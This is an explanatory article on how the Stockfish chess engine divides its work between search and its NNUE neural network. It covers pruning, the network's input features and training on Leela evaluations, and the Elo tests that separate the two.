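# What Stockfish's neural network knows about chess, and how much of the engine's play comes from search

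## How a chess engine chooses a move

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine, a program that takes a chess position and returns the move it rates best. It is far stronger than any human player, and in 2026 it won the Top Chess Engine Championship, a long-running contest between chess programs, for the twelfth season in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It chooses a move mainly by combining a search, which plays out possible continuations move by move, with a small neural network, which scores the positions the search reaches. A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable constants, which training tunes on examples until the outputs are roughly right. Until 2020 the engine scored positions with a hand-written formula, and anyone could read in it what counted in White's favour or Black's.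 The network has no such readable list, so it is hard to tell how much of the engine's strength comes from the network's scores and how much from the search, or what the network has learned about chess, including whether it represents the board or the rules at all.

### Building and pruning the tree

*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) divides a chess program into move generation, search and evaluation, and this division still fits Stockfish. Suppose it is White's turn. The rules code, which is hand-written rather than learned, lists White's legal moves. The search tries one of them on an internal board, the rules code lists Black's replies, the search tries one of those, and so on. The positions form a tree with the current position at its root, and each level of the tree is one ply, a move by one side. When the search reaches checkmate or stalemate, the rules determine the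 result. Otherwise the search has to stop at some point, and the network then supplies an evaluation, which is a number for how good the position is for one side, without playing any moves ahead.

The network does not generate moves. If someone replaced it with a random number generator, Stockfish would play terribly, but its moves would still be legal. Legal moves are therefore not evidence that the network has learned the rules.

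An engine can't search to the end of the game from an ordinary position because there are too many possible continuations. Marsland puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at about 35. At that rate, looking four plies ahead leads to about 1.5 million final positions, and looking eight plies ahead leads to more than two trillion. The engine therefore has to stop searching at some point and use its evaluation to estimate how the rest of the game will go.

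A two-ply tree is enough to show how an engine uses scores to choose a move. White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The scores are from White's point of view, in centipawns, the small units engines use to report an advantage.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +40 |
| A | A2 | +10 |
| B | B1 | −30 |
| B | B2 | not examined |

The search starts with A. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth +10, not +40. Under this rule, called minimax, the search takes the maximum score where White chooses and the minimum where Black chooses. The search then moves to B, where the first reply, B1, scores −30. B is worth at most −30 whatever B2 scores, because Black can always choose B1. White already has +10 from A, so the search skips B2, along with whatever lies below it in a deeper tree, and passes +10 back to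 the root. The engine plays A and expects A2 in reply.

Alpha-beta search is minimax with this kind of skipping built in. It tracks two numbers: alpha, the score White can already count on, and beta, the score Black can already hold White to. After A, alpha is +10, and after B1, beta is −30. The search skips the rest of a branch whenever beta is no higher than alpha. The move and score at the root are still the same as under full minimax. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) compares the two methods, searching three plies deep on a position with a checkmate available in one move. Plain minimax visited 46,828 positions, while alpha-beta visited 9,050.

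The saving depends on the order of the moves. Had the search above begun with B, it would have had to score all four final positions, because a poor first move gives White no good score to measure the others against. In the best case, with the strongest move first at every point, a tree with W moves per position and a depth of D plies needs only

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets round D/2 up and down. For the small tree that is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, as in the table. For 35 moves and eight plies it is about three million instead of two trillion. Roughly speaking, good ordering lets a program look twice as far ahead for the same work.

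Stockfish also prunes in ways that don't guarantee the same result as a full search. It skips moves that look unpromising, searches others to a reduced depth, and searches forcing lines, such as checks, beyond the normal depth. Marsland thought most such pruning unreliable and advised against it. Stockfish's FAQ calls the engine the most aggressive of all in both pruning and extensions, and reports that version 15.1, at a depth of 50, considered about 1.5 moves per ply out of the 20 to 40 available. This figure is the fiftieth root of the number of positions searched, so it corresponds to about 640 million positions. Because of this pruning, Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short checkmate until it reaches a high depth, even though plain minimax would have found it early. To reduce such errors, the engine searches repeatedly, to depth 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, and each search can explore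 branches that an earlier one pruned.

The network's scores are used to evaluate positions at the ends of the branches, but they also steer the search. *General terms*, a glossary from Stockfish's documentation, describes "futility pruning", in which the search skips quiet moves if the evaluation of the current position is below alpha by some margin. A more accurate evaluation therefore changes which positions the search reaches. The search also affects the evaluations. The announcement of Stockfish 18 describes a "Correction History" that adjusts evaluations according to patterns found during the search, so the number the search compares is not always the one the network produced. Because each affects the other, it is difficult to separate the network's contribution to the engine's play from that of the search.

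### Captures and the horizon

A search that always stopped at a fixed depth would blunder by evaluating some positions partway through an exchange of captures. Klein gives the example of a line whose last move is White's queen capturing a defended knight. An evaluation at that point scores White as a knight ahead, although Black takes the queen on the next move.

The remedy is quiescence search. When the main search runs out of depth, a second, narrower search continues with captures and other forcing moves until the position is quiet, meaning that no such exchange is pending. In Klein's example, it would play out Black's recapture, and the score would show a queen lost for a knight. Stockfish's main search calls the quiescence search at depth zero because "tactical moves may confuse the static eval", according to the source code reproduced in the blog post *Quiescent Search* (2026). The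 static evaluation is the score of a position as it stands. The network's accuracy therefore matters more in quiet positions, where a misleading score may well decide the move, than in the middle of an exchange, where it does limited harm if the search goes on to play the exchange out.

Quiescence search does not remove the problem entirely. Marsland describes a position in which Black is bound to lose the queen to a bishop but can push four pawns into the bishop's path. White uses a move to capture each pawn. After eight plies all four are gone and the queen is still on the board. A program that searches only that far, with a quiescence search limited to captures, would score the position as if the pawns had saved the queen, an error chess programmers call the horizon effect.

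Once the branches have scores, minimax carries those scores back to the root. According to SPEC, which sets processor benchmarks and uses Stockfish 15 as one of them, the result is a score and a principal variation, the best line of play the search found for both sides. The engine plays the first move of that line.

Stockfish 19 evaluates positions with a single neural network, which the developers call NNUE, for efficiently updatable neural network. SPEC's version still used the hand-written formula, now called the classical evaluation, for lopsided positions. Stockfish 16.1 removed that formula and added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, which Stockfish 19 dropped. According to the FAQ, NNUE needs less than a millionth of a second per position. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second.

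### Elo and centipawns

Two scales come up constantly in work on chess engines, and people easily misread both.

Elo measures the strength of players. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the expected score of the stronger player per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 100 rating points gives 0.64 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. In the 2026 championship final, Stockfish beat the engine Reckless by 59 points to 41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. A score of 59% corresponds to a lead of about 63 Elo. The FAQ's imaginary match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws gives a similar lead of about 60 Elo, even though it looks far more one-sided, because the formula uses only the total score, which is 58.5%. Draws reduce the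 differences between top engines, so testers often start games from positions that already favour one side. An Elo difference depends on the thinking time, the starting positions and the pool of opponents, so figures from different tests cannot simply be added together.

Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In older engines, a score of 100 meant an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Stockfish's developers dropped that meaning in November 2022. Developer Joost VandeVondele explained in a note to the code, which appears in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), that the scale had begun to drift after the switch to a neural network. A position that Stockfish would win half the time against itself scored 113 centipawns in June 2020 and 167 in July 2022. Since the change, 100 centipawns means by definition a 50% chance of winning from that position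 when Stockfish plays itself with one minute per side plus 0.6 seconds per move. The developers refit the scale from time to time, and the January 2026 refit, also listed by Next Chess Move, used 3.1 million games.

A side with a 50% chance of winning is ahead, though, because games can also be drawn. *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, gives the following percentages for Stockfish 15.1 around move 32, with evaluations in units of 100 centipawns.

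| Evaluation | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 0.3 |
| +0.50 | 5.4 | 94.6 | 0.0 |
| +1.00 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 0.0 |
| +1.50 | 94.5 | 5.5 | 0.0 |

At +1.00, the side that is ahead wins half the games and draws practically all the rest. A position at +0.50 is a near-certain draw, while one at +1.50 is a near-certain win. These odds apply when Stockfish plays an equal opponent, and they would be very different for two amateurs playing from the same positions.

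### Leela, a different division of labour

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela for short, is an open-source engine that puts much more of the work into its network. It follows the design of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets out the steps. The network has two main outputs: a policy head, which gives a probability for each move, and a value head, which gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search grows its tree by one position at a time. Starting from the root, it follows at each point the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average value found so far below that move and

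U = c · P · √N_total / (1 + N).

Here P is the policy head's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, N_total is the number of visits to the position it starts from, and c is a constant. The search first visits moves to which the policy head gives a high probability. As N grows, U shrinks and the choice depends more on the move's average result. When the search reaches a new position, it runs the network once, adds the value to the averages along the path back to the root, and starts again. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

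A recent released version of Leela's network has 15 layers and the same dimensions as a model with 191 million parameters (adjustable constants), according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). The network is slow to run, so Leela normally uses graphics processors and scores positions in batches, and it searches far fewer positions than Stockfish does. Leela's rules code removes illegal moves from the policy head's list, so, as with Stockfish, the engine's legal play doesn't show that its network knows the rules. The two projects are rivals, but Stockfish's developers now train their network on positions that a Leela network has scored.

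### What it means for a network to represent something

When a network processes a position, it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called its internal activity, before it produces an output. Researchers have two main ways to find out how these numbers relate to chess.

Researchers train a small separate model, called a probe, to read a chosen fact from the network's internal activity, such as whether the white queen is under attack. If the probe succeeds on positions it was not trained on, the activity contains that information in a readable form. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the fact itself from the placement of the pieces.

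In an intervention, researchers change a network's internal activity and compare its output before and after. In one common version, activation patching, they run the network on two slightly different positions and copy part of the activity from one run into the other. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) applies this method to Leela's network.

The question "does the network represent attacks on the queen?" combines three questions that these methods can separate. One is whether the information is present, which a probe can answer.

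It also matters where a network's information came from. Since version 18, Stockfish's program has computed which pieces are under threat and supplied this to its network as input features. A probe that found threats in this network would be correct, but the finding would be close to trivial. Leela's network receives the placement of the pieces, recent positions and a few details such as castling rights, but no list of threats, so the same finding there would mean that the network had done some computation itself.

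A network can represent information that does not affect its output. Even an accurate probe cannot rule this out, so testing for an effect requires an intervention on the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Leela's network represents future moves and, separately, that these representations are crucial to its output in certain positions. The paper uses "Leela" to mean the network alone, without the search around it.

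An intervention on Stockfish's network may shift its evaluation of a position without changing the engine's move. The network's output is a score for one position among millions, and the search may prune that position, find a better line elsewhere or adjust the score.

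## What the network's design supplies and leaves out

The design of Stockfish's network determines some of what it can and can't represent, before any training. The developers choose which facts about a position the network receives and what arithmetic it does with them. Both choices are in the engine's public source code, so finding them doesn't require a probe. The network receives the placement of every piece but nothing about castling rights, en passant or repetition.

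### One evaluation, step by step

The oldest inputs still in use are called HalfKAv2_hm. Each is either on or off and combines a king's square, a kind of piece and that piece's square, for example "own king on e1, own knight on g1". The program makes two lists of these features, one around White's king and one around Black's, and labels the pieces "us" and "them" instead of White and Black. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, a blog article on the 2020 network, calls the lists the "worldviews" of the two kings. Both lists matter because each player wants to protect one king and attack the other.

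The header file in which Stockfish's developers define these features has 11 kinds of piece: own and enemy pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, plus one kind that the two kings share. The kings can share because every feature already gives the square of the list's own king, so a king anywhere else must be the opponent's. A king can stand on 64 squares, but the program mirrors the board left to right whenever the king is on files a to d. That leaves 32 king squares, and the number of features in each list is

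32 × 11 × 64 = 22,528.

At most 32 of the network's input features are on at once, because a position has at most 32 pieces. Mirroring the board loses little information, because chess is symmetrical between left and right apart from castling.

Each feature has its own column of learned weights. To evaluate a position, the network takes a fixed starting column b and adds the columns W of all the features that are on:

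a = b + Σ W_i.

Programmers call the result the accumulator, and each list has its own. In Stockfish's code from 2025, just before the developers added threats to the inputs, each accumulator held 3,072 sums. The first layer therefore had about 69 million weights, nearly all of the network's weights.

So far the network has only added numbers. A knight on f3 contributes an amount that depends on where the king is, but not on any other piece. The next step clips the sums, which lets the effect of one piece depend on others. In the 2020 network, anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 127 becomes 127. Suppose one sum starts at −80, a certain bishop adds 60 and a certain pawn adds 60. With either piece alone the sum is −20, which becomes 0. With both it is 40, so the clipped value rises above 0 only when both pieces are present.

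The program then joins the two clipped accumulators, starting with the one for the side to move. This order is the network's only information about whose turn it is. The joined numbers go through two small layers, which had 15 and 32 outputs in the 2025 code, and a last step reduces the result to a single number.

There are eight sets of these small layers, each with its own weights. The program picks one by counting the pieces on the board, kings and pawns included:

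bucket = ⌊(pieces − 1) / 4⌋.

A position with 29 to 32 pieces uses bucket 7, and one with four or fewer uses bucket 0. So an opening and an endgame share the big first layer, but different small layers process its output.

A second route skips the small layers. Every feature also has eight single weights, one per bucket, which the network adds up and sends directly to the output. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the developers added this shortcut to help the network learn positions with unbalanced material. It works much like the tables in older engines that valued each piece by its square, except that training sets the values and they also depend on the king's position.

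The evaluation code in a copy of Stockfish from early 2026 combines the piece-square score P and the small layers' score Q as

(125 P + 131 Q) / 128.

If P is 400 and Q is −100, in the engine's internal units, the result is about 288. The code then reduces this slightly because P and Q differ, here to about 280. It also scales the score up when more material remains, mixes in a term called optimism, which comes from the search, and keeps the score below the range reserved for wins found in an endgame database. These adjustments are all hand-written formulas, applied before any correction by the search.

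### What one knight move changes

From the starting position, White plays the knight from g1 to f3. Both kings are on their home squares, and the small layers stay in bucket 7 because there are still 32 pieces. In each list one feature switches off and another switches on. The numbers in brackets are the features' places in the list.

| List | Switches off | Switches on |
|---|---|---|
| White's king on e1 | own knight on g1 (21,958) | own knight on f3 (21,973) |
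| Black's king on e8 | enemy knight on g1 (22,078) | enemy knight on f3 (22,061) |

The numbers follow from a formula in Stockfish's code:

index = square + 64 × kind of piece + 704 × king bucket.

The squares are numbered from 0 (a1) to 63 (h8), so f3 is 21. A friendly knight is kind 2, and a king on e1 has bucket 31, so the index is 21 + 128 + 21,824 = 21,973. The program flips the board top to bottom before making Black's list. The knight on f3 then counts as an enemy knight on f6, and Black's king counts as standing on e1.

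White's accumulator becomes

a_new = a_old − W_21,958 + W_21,973.

All 3,072 sums can change, since each column has an entry for every one of them, and so can the eight piece-square sums. The program still adds or subtracts only two columns per list, or four in all, whereas starting from scratch would mean adding 64. This saving is why the network is called "efficiently updatable". Because the network uses whole numbers, the updated sums exactly match those from a fresh calculation.

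A capture needs one more subtraction in each list, for the captured piece. A king move takes more work, because the king's square is part of every feature in its own list, so the program has to replace them all. In the opponent's list, the king is updated like any other piece. Any move may change most of the inputs to the small layers, so the network recalculates those layers every time, which is why they have to be small.

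### From shogi to threats and pawn pairs

The design comes from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The Chessprogramming wiki traces it to a 2018 paper by Yu Nasu, which other programmers adapted for Stockfish. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, an encyclopedia entry, the code entered the official engine in August 2020, and Stockfish 12, the first release to use it, followed on 2 September. Stockfish at first used the network alongside its classical evaluation. An August patch, listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200809-1926* (2020), made the choice between the two depend partly on how many pawns were left.

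That first chess network still had traces of shogi. Each list had 64 × 641 = 41,024 features, and cp4space notes that one of the 641 was an unused leftover from the port. The program also rotated the board by 180 degrees for Black, which in the starting position puts Black's king on d1, while White's is on e1. This rotation is the natural symmetry in shogi but not in chess. In the forum discussion *NNUE incomplete?*, the programmer Nguyen Hong Pham calls it incorrect and is very surprised that the network worked so well anyway.

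The sizes changed considerably in the next versions. The figures for August 2021 come from the developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021), which introduced the mirrored king.

| Network | Features per list | Sums per list | Small layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 41,024 | 256 | 32, 32 |
| May 2021 | 45,056 | 512 | 16, 32 |
| August 2021 | 22,528 | 1,024 | 8, 32 |
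| 2025, before threats | 22,528 | 3,072 | 15, 32 |

The first layer became twelve times as wide, while the small layers shrank. According to the August 2021 note, halving the first small layer from 16 outputs to 8 did little harm to playing strength. More of the network's processing thus moved into the first layer, which the program can update with little computation.

In August 2023 the developers deleted the classical evaluation from the code. Stockfish's documentation contrasts the handcrafted chess concepts in that evaluation with the network's "basic inputs", such as piece positions alone. The contrast has been less clear since November 2025, when the inputs began to include some chess concepts too.

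That month the developers added threat inputs, which the public first received in Stockfish 18. In their note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), they define these as pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the square the second stands on, though they call this an extremely simplified explanation. The attacked piece can belong to either side, so the pairs include defended pieces as well as threatened ones. Three other engines, Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess, had already used the idea.

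On this definition, moving the knight from g1 to f3 changes more than the knight's square. Two relations switch off, because the knight no longer guards the pawn on e2 and the rook on h1 no longer guards the knight. Six switch on. The knight now guards the pawns on d2 and h2 and "attacks" its own king on e1. The pawns on e2 and g2 now guard the knight, and the rook guards the bishop on f1 because nothing stands between them any more. The rook hasn't moved, but the rules code detects that its line has opened and passes this to the network.

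Threat inputs made the network slower but the engine stronger. The developers tested them at three thinking times, and the reported wins and losses correspond to gains of roughly 2 Elo in short games, 4 in longer ones and 7 in very long ones. On ARM processors, the kind in most phones, they estimated a gain of 13.9 Elo in the longer games. These estimates are rough because the tests stop once the result is clear enough. Some observers were puzzled that the gains grew with thinking time. In the forum thread *Stockfish TI is coming* (Hai, Modern Times and Pohl, 2025), Carl Bicknell had expected a better evaluation to help most when the engine searches few positions. Another participant, syzygy, replied that the engine needs enough time to make up for its lost speed, and that a more accurate evaluation may also make the search more efficient.

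Pham points out that attacks follow from the locations of the pieces, so a network could in principle compute them without threat inputs. The Elo gain therefore doesn't show that earlier networks failed to detect which pieces were under attack. The update also included a newly trained network and small changes to its number formats, so the matches didn't isolate the effect of the new inputs. They do show that the whole package made the engine stronger despite slowing it down.

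Still, the older networks may have computed attacks only incompletely. Whether a rook attacks a piece at the other end of a file depends on every square in between, but the first layer adds up each piece's contribution separately. To detect an open line, the network would have to clip these sums and combine them in layers with 15 and 32 outputs. It could do this for some common patterns, but doing it for every line on the board would take up a lot of its capacity. A threat input makes that work unnecessary. In early 2021, a participant in a Hacker News discussion of the cp4space article *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* reported that the leading experimental network already took in attack information for each square.

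The developers soon began removing some of the new inputs. In February 2026 they dropped the features for pieces attacking kings, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026). This saved 13 megabytes, and their tests showed no loss of strength. The result is little evidence about whether the network needs to know about attacks on the king, because a piece that attacks the enemy king gives check, and the engine doesn't run the network on positions in check. The only such features that could still be on in an evaluated position were for pieces "attacking" their own king, like the knight on f3, and such an attack means nothing in chess. According to a note two weeks later in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458* (2026), all king-related threats had gone, including those in which the king is the attacker.

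An April 2026 update, described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026), then added inputs for pawns. It treats a pawn as threatening the square in front of it if another pawn stands there. Pawns can't capture straight ahead, so this isn't a real threat, but the developers used the existing method of encoding threats to indicate which pawns are blocked. Tests with longer games suggest a gain of about 1.4 Elo.

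Stockfish 19's network, SFNNv16, adds pawn-pair features and removes redundant threat features. Every HalfKAv2_hm feature includes the king, so the later layers previously had to detect a pair of neighbouring pawns, in the same way as an attack by a rook. The engine programmer H. G. Muller argues for inputs of this kind in a discussion with Grant in *Alternatives to King-Pawn, King-All NNUE encoding*. Muller says that shogi is a race to checkmate where the relation between king and pawns is crucial, while in chess the pawn structure often dominates.

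Stockfish 19 dropped a smaller network that the engine had used when one side had a large lead in material. That network had only 128 sums per list and never received threat inputs. The developers removed it in May 2026 even though the change had failed two tests, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026). Without it, the engine lost about half an Elo point over 387,000 very long games and about 3 points in short games. One developer measured a slowdown of about 2.5% and argued that this alone should have lost more Elo, so the small network's poorer evaluations must have been doing some harm. One test game contained a fortress, a defensive setup that holds the draw despite a large material deficit. The old version seemed to misjudge it because the material difference sent every position to the small network.

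Some of the threat inputs correspond to combinations that can never occur. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260409-1953* (2026), training had left random values between −1 and 1 in the weights for these inputs. A researcher searching the weights for patterns could easily mistake this noise for something the network had learned.

### What never reaches the network

The HalfKAv2_hm features record only which pieces are on which squares. The features added later, for threats, blocked pawns and pawn pairs, can all be derived from that same placement. Several rules of chess depend on more than placement.

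The network's inputs don't include castling rights. Two positions can have every piece on the same squares, with White's king on e1 and a rook on h1, but differ in whether White may still castle, because in one of them the king has moved and come back. The inputs are identical, so the network must give both positions the same output, however it is trained. A probe for castling rights might still do better than chance on this network, since a king that isn't on e1 can't castle, but it would only be detecting where the pieces are.

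The same goes for en passant, the capture of a pawn that has just moved two squares, because the inputs don't record the last move. They don't record earlier positions either, so the network can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which would make the game a draw. The rest of the engine handles these rules and checks the game's history for repetitions. cp4space considers the gaps acceptable because the network is only an approximation that takes little computation.

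The fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw after 100 plies without a capture or a pawn move. The network doesn't receive the count, but the evaluation code applies it afterwards. In the early-2026 version, a score v becomes

v − v × n / 199

after n such plies. A score of 200 shrinks to about 160 at 40 plies, and to about half just before the draw. In a forum thread, chrisw (2025), in *Why don't engines consider the 50-move rule?*, objects that a formula of this kind is way off at a count of 100, and calls it a hand-coded heuristic. Another participant recalls that an older version did fall to zero at 100, and that the developers changed it because tuning favoured the milder reduction. The divisor was 212 in the 2025 copy of Stockfish's code, so they evidently keep adjusting it. When Stockfish's evaluation drifts towards zero as the pieces shuffle back and forth, part of the drift comes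 from this line of code, which says nothing about whether the network recognises a lack of progress.

The network also never receives a position in which the side to move is in check; the search has to deal with the check first. The evaluation function begins with an assertion that there is no check, and the engine's diagnostic output prints "none (in check)" instead of a score. Every checkmate is also a check, so the network never scores a checkmate and has no need to recognise one, though it may well have learned that an exposed king is dangerous.

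The network also does not check whether a position is legal. The input list has places for pawns on all 64 squares, although the rules forbid pawns on the first and last ranks, so 32 × 2 × 16 = 1,024 features in each list can never be switched on in a legal game. Given a position with such a pawn, the network would still return a number. Hand-written code is supposed to reject these positions beforehand, but Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260610-1044* (2026) describes a mistake that a developer found in that code in June 2026. A check meant to reject pawns on the first and eighth ranks tested only the squares a1, b1 and c1. Correcting the code fixed the mistake without any retraining.

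### Whose judgement the weights contain

A network is trained on positions labeled with the scores it should learn to produce. For the first chess networks, Stockfish itself produced these labels by combining its classical evaluation with a search, and the network learned to predict the score without searching. According to Stockfish's documentation, this involved millions of positions at moderate search depth. The process can be repeated by using the new network in the engine to produce better labels for the next one. According to a reader's comment under the cp4space article, the early networks were made this way.

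The labels didn't have to be engine scores alone. For the August 2021 network, the developers trained first with a setting λ of 1 and then with 0.8. In their training program the target is

λ × (expected result according to the score) + (1 − λ) × (actual result of the game).

If the score implies an expected result of 0.7 and the game was drawn, a λ of 0.8 gives a target of 0.66. A network trained this way learns mainly from an engine's scores, with a small correction from the game's result.

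In recent versions, the evaluations used for training have come from Leela. Stockfish 16 continued to use Leela's data, according to its release notes, and Stockfish 18's developers trained on more than 100 billion positions with Leela evaluations. Stockfish 19 used hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. Rescoring replaces the score stored with each position, so that labels from many sources follow one standard. The network can't simply memorise this many scores. Even the 2025 version has only 69 million first-layer weights, fewer than one for every thousand positions in a set of 100 billion, so it has to learn patterns that carry over from one position to another.

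Machine-learning researchers call this distillation, in which a small, fast network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger, slower one. It complicates any claim about what Stockfish's network discovered about chess. If the network values an active rook highly, it may have learned this from Leela's scores rather than from games won with active rooks. Leela's scores also depend on search, because each Leela network, according to cp4space, trains on positions that the previous one evaluated with deep look-ahead. Some results of search therefore end up in the weights of Stockfish's network, although it doesn't look at future moves when it evaluates a position.

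Stockfish's smaller network can't imitate Leela's completely. Leela's network also receives castling rights and recent positions, so it can give different scores to two positions that produce the same input for Stockfish's network. When both appear in training with different labels, Stockfish's network can only learn a value between them.

The final test of a new network is how well it plays, not how closely it agrees with Leela. In 2021 the developers saved many versions during training and kept the one that played best when the engine searched 20,000 positions per move. They still decide by playing games, and a network that imitates its labels more closely can lose if it is slower. In August 2026, shortly before Stockfish 19, they adopted a network trained with a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. According to their note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*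 (2026), only 50–52% of its activations were zero, down from more than 60%. The engine can skip zeros, so the new network was slower, and it lost about 0.6 Elo in short games. When the developers measured thinking time by the number of positions searched, which removes the penalty for being slow, it gained between 3 and 4 Elo. In very long games on an ordinary clock, it gained nearly 2.

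## Matches that separate evaluation from search

Testers find out what one part of an engine contributes by changing only that part and playing the two versions against each other. Stockfish's developers have done this with the evaluation, the thinking time and the speed.

### A new evaluation under the same search

In August 2020 Stockfish contained both the classical evaluation and the first network, and a setting switched between them. The search was the same either way, so a match between the two settings isolates the evaluation about as well as any test can. In the 60,000 games reported in Stockfish's announcement, played at 10+0.1 (10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move), the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of 93 Elo. Over another 40,000 games at 20+0.2, with eight processor threads per engine, it gained 89 Elo.

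By August 2023, when the developers deleted the classical evaluation, it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's documentation. Much of the growth in this gap must come from better networks. But the developers had also spent three years testing search changes with the network in place, so the search may no longer have suited the classical evaluation.

Comparing whole releases gives different numbers. Stockfish's page of test data lists a tournament at 5+0.05 in which Stockfish 12, the first release with a network, finished 174 Elo above Stockfish 11. Those games began from UHO, a book of openings that already favour one side. With a book of three-move openings, the lead was 217 Elo, so the choice of openings changed the result by more than 40 points. Neither figure measures the network alone, because Stockfish 12 also contained changes to the search.

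### More time and less speed

Giving an engine more time leaves its evaluation unchanged. In an older test on the same page, Stockfish played 1,000 games against a copy of itself with eight times the thinking time. The time controls were 60+0.6 and 480+4.8, and the games started from a book of eight-move openings. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a gain of 218 Elo.

Extra time adds less Elo when the engine already has more of it. rebel13.nl's *Experiments* describes similar matches with Stockfish 9. Giving one copy eight times as long as the other added 253 Elo when the other had 15 seconds for 40 moves, but 173 when it had a minute. Doubling the time added 109 Elo at 15 seconds and about 45 at 20 minutes, though the longer match had only 100 games.

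In August 2023 the developers measured how much speed alone adds to Stockfish's strength. They turned off the network's incremental updates, which left every evaluation the same but cut the speed from 1.29 million positions per second to 0.70 million. In games with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move, using the UHO (Unbalanced Human Openings) book, the slower version was 68 Elo weaker, give or take 10.

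That result allows a rough correction for speed in the 2020 match. Stockfish typically ran at about half its classical speed with the network, so it gained the 93 Elo despite a considerably slower search. If halving the speed lowered its rating by between 68 Elo, as in the 2023 test, and 109, as in the very short games with Stockfish 9, the network's evaluations were worth roughly 160 to 200 Elo at an equal number of positions. This is only a guess, since it combines results from different versions, openings and time controls.

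The developers also measured how much extra time an old version needs to keep up with a new one. The table gives Stockfish 17's Elo lead over Stockfish 14. Stockfish 17 always had the time in the column heading, and Stockfish 14 had that time or a multiple of it.

| Stockfish 14's time | 10+0.1, UHO | 10+0.1, three-move book | 60+0.6, UHO | 60+0.6, three-move book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 165 | 108 | 164 | 72 |
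| 4 times | 42 | 11 | 88 | 19 |
| 6 times | 7 | −5 | 63 | 12 |
| 8 times | −18 | −15 | 46 | 7 |

In the short games, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time to match its opponent. For the longer games, the developers give a factor of 16. That must be an extrapolation, because the matches they list stop at eight times, where Stockfish 14 was still behind. Both the network and the search changed between these versions, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone. The same applies to the gain of up to 44 Elo from Stockfish 18 to Stockfish 19, the latest release.

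The 93 Elo for the network and the 218 for eight times the time don't mean that search matters more than twice as much as evaluation. The tests used different versions, time controls and openings. More importantly, there is no common scale for measuring the size of the two changes, and with only twice the time, the gain might well have been smaller than the network's. Speeds can't be compared across versions either, since a slower network can make a stronger engine, as it did with the threat inputs.

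### How narrow the search has become

More time lets the engine search more positions, but the search has also changed in how it spends them. The effective branching factor b is the number of moves per ply that would produce the observed number of positions N at a depth of d:

b = N^(1/d).

From the starting position, Stockfish 9 searched 6,651,739 positions to reach depth 20, so b = 6,651,739^(1/20) ≈ 2.19. Stockfish 17 needed 631,058, which gives b ≈ 1.95. Because this difference compounds at every ply, Stockfish 17's tree is less than a tenth the size at depth 20. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering and 35 legal moves per position would have to score about 5.5 quadrillion final positions to reach the same depth.

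Adding the neural network did not by itself narrow the search tree. To reach depth 20, the last version with only classical evaluation searched 2,223,954 positions and Stockfish 12 searched 2,233,676, a branching factor of 2.08 for both. Most of the narrowing from Stockfish 12 to Stockfish 17 came in later releases, which changed both the search and the network.

Each of these counts comes from a single search of one position, and they fluctuate from depth to depth. The factor also falls as the search gets deeper, to about 1.49 for Stockfish 17 at depth 50. "Depth 20" doesn't mean the same thing in two versions, because the newer one skips more moves to reach it. A narrow tree is only an advantage if the engine seldom skips a move that matters. Matches can test this, unlike a count of positions.

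### Playing with almost no search

Another approach is to remove almost all of the search. This is awkward with Stockfish because its network can't choose a move on its own. The closest substitute is a search to depth 1, which tries each legal move and compares the results, but that normally includes the quiescence search as well.

In the forum thread *Stockfish evaluation elo rating*, xr_a_y asks whether a figure of 1800 Elo for the old evaluation includes quiescence search. The replies disagree about what such a rating would mean. One programmer points out that without quiescence search the engine would "drop pieces pretty regularly". In *What are Stockfish and Komodo estimated rating for these 5 depths*, a participant suggests a rating of about 1200 for Komodo, another engine, at depth 1, give or take 200. Neither number is a careful measurement, and neither concerns Stockfish's current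 network.

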